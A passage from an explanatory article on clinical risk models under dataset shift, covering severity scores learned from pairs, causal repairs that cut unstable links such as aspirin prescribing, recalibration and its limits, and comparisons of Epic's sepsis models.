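They tested this on an invented disease that raises either temperature or the white blood cell count. Logistic regression learned from deaths, while the severity score learned from pairs:

| Treatment in training data | Treatment in test data | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, severity score |
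|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Often for high temperature | None | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| Often for high temperature | Often for high white cell count | 0.510 | 0.978 |

The comparison gives the severity score an advantage. The researchers built the pairs from the rule that a higher temperature or white cell count is worse, and they had designed the disease to follow that rule. Logistic regression had to learn the rule from the data on deaths.

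On real records of 16,234 intensive-care patients in Boston, the score lost little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary model. The better of its two versions predicted septic shock with an AUROC of 0.859 or 0.878, depending on how smooth the researchers made it, against 0.864 for the ordinary model. But both models were built and tested at the same hospital, so the result doesn't show that the score would stay accurate if treatment changed. The team also filled gaps by linear interpolation, which uses the next measurement as well as the last one, so a live system might do worse.

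Dyagilev and Saria used a sepsis guideline to rank the states in each pair. To apply it, they searched for infection codes and for words such as "septic" in discharge notes, so the ranking depended partly on whether doctors had recognised the infection. Asking doctors to compare patients directly would avoid relying on the codes, but it would take doctors' time and still reflect their judgement.

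### Cutting the unstable link

Developers who know which habits differ between hospitals can try to build a model that ignores them. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, explain their method with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors give smokers aspirin because of their risk of heart disease, but the data don't record smoking:

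hospital's prescribing policy → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer

aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer

An ordinary model treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, and so of cancer. That link depends on the hospital's policy. The repair removes both arrows that point into aspirin, as if someone had assigned the drug from outside, and keeps the arrow from aspirin to chest pain. With T for cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin, the model becomes

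P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

where do(A) means that aspirin has been set from outside. The model still uses the fact that aspirin relieves pain, which is true everywhere.

Suppose that 2 percent of all patients have lung cancer, but 6 percent of those on aspirin do. Among patients on aspirin, 40 percent of those with cancer and 5 percent of those without it have chest pain. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, the ordinary model gives a risk of 34 percent and the repaired one 14 percent. The repaired model is correct at a hospital that gives aspirin to everyone, but at the original hospital, where the correct figure is 34 percent, it underestimates the risk by more than half.

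A test order would lose even more predictive value than aspirin. Aspirin remains useful because it helps to explain the patient's pain, but an order by itself changes nothing in the body, so it no longer helps prediction once the arrows into it are removed. In the earlier ward example, this repair would reduce the AUROC of an order alone from 0.77 to 0.5.

In simulations, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that ordinary regression was more accurate when conditions stayed close to those in training, and that the repaired model was more accurate when they changed a lot. They also tested both on real bicycle-hire data, where the conditions differed by season rather than by hospital. The repaired model's squared error ranged from 7 percent lower than ordinary regression's to 15 percent higher, and was lower in four of eight tests. These figures illustrate the trade-off but can't be applied to patients.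 *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains more generally that stable models limit worst-case error, while unstable ones can do better on average.

The diagram is also hard to draw, because nobody knows all the arrows for a record with thousands of variables. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, learn a partial diagram from several datasets, let the developer mark which variables are likely to shift, and search for the most accurate model that is stable to those shifts. They applied this method to predicting patient deaths. The basic search tries every subset of the features, about a million for 20 features, though faster approximate searches exist.

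Lasko and colleagues would rather keep the unstable information and isolate it. They propose one model for each hospital that infers the patient's true condition from the local record, and a shared model that predicts the outcome from that condition. In their best example, a system that used eye scans to refer patients had an error rate of 5.5 percent, which rose to 46 percent on a new type of scanner. The rate fell to 3 percent after the developers retrained only the part that identifies layers of tissue. Experts could label those layers by sight, but the true condition behind a health record is much harder to label. Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their idea.

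### What recalibration restores

Most hospitals will find it easier to adjust a model than to rebuild it. Recalibration takes the old predicted risk, p, and fits two numbers, α and β, to recent patients:

new log odds = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

In the ward example, where a blood test became almost routine, the old model kept predicting a risk of 34 percent for patients with a test order and 2 percent for those without one. The true risks had fallen to 9 and 1 percent. Setting α to −1.91 and β to 0.70 corrects both predictions. The AUROC stays at 0.70 because the formula doesn't change how patients are ranked.

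Recalibration can also underestimate some patients' risk when the same score can arise for different reasons. Suppose that a model predicts a risk of 34 percent for 100 patients, 90 of them because of a test order and 10 because of very low blood pressure. The actual risk is now 9 percent for the patients with the order but still 34 percent for those with low blood pressure. Recalibration gives all 100 patients a risk of about 12 percent, which is right on average but far too low for the 10 with low blood pressure. Fixing this requires retraining, so that the weight on the order can change without affecting the weight on blood pressure.

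Nor does recalibration address the treatment paradox, because it fits the predictions to outcomes under current care.

Recalibration suits a model like the one for kidney injury in veterans, whose calibration drifted while its ability to rank patients by risk held steady. Recalibration would have done little for the Boston models that lost their inputs when the hospital changed its record system. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes statistical tests for choosing the least drastic update that will work, from recalibration to full retraining.

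Small hospitals may not have enough outcomes for either. With n cases, the ratio of observed to predicted cases has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√n, or about 20 percent for 25 cases. Watching the inputs gives an earlier warning, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) examined this approach using MIMIC-IV. But someone at the hospital still has to find out why the inputs changed.

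### A revised model beside its original

In a recent study, Wong and colleagues compared Epic's two sepsis models on the same patients and found that the revised one was more accurate. But Epic had changed several things at once, including the label, the algorithm and the training data, so the study can't show which change helped.

The study also compared accuracy, not patients' outcomes. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that many accurate prediction models will show no benefit in cluster-randomised trials, because accuracy doesn't make a prediction useful for choosing treatment. Hospitals that still use Epic's original model could switch to the revised one ward by ward, in random order, to test whether it changes who gets antibiotics in time and who survives.
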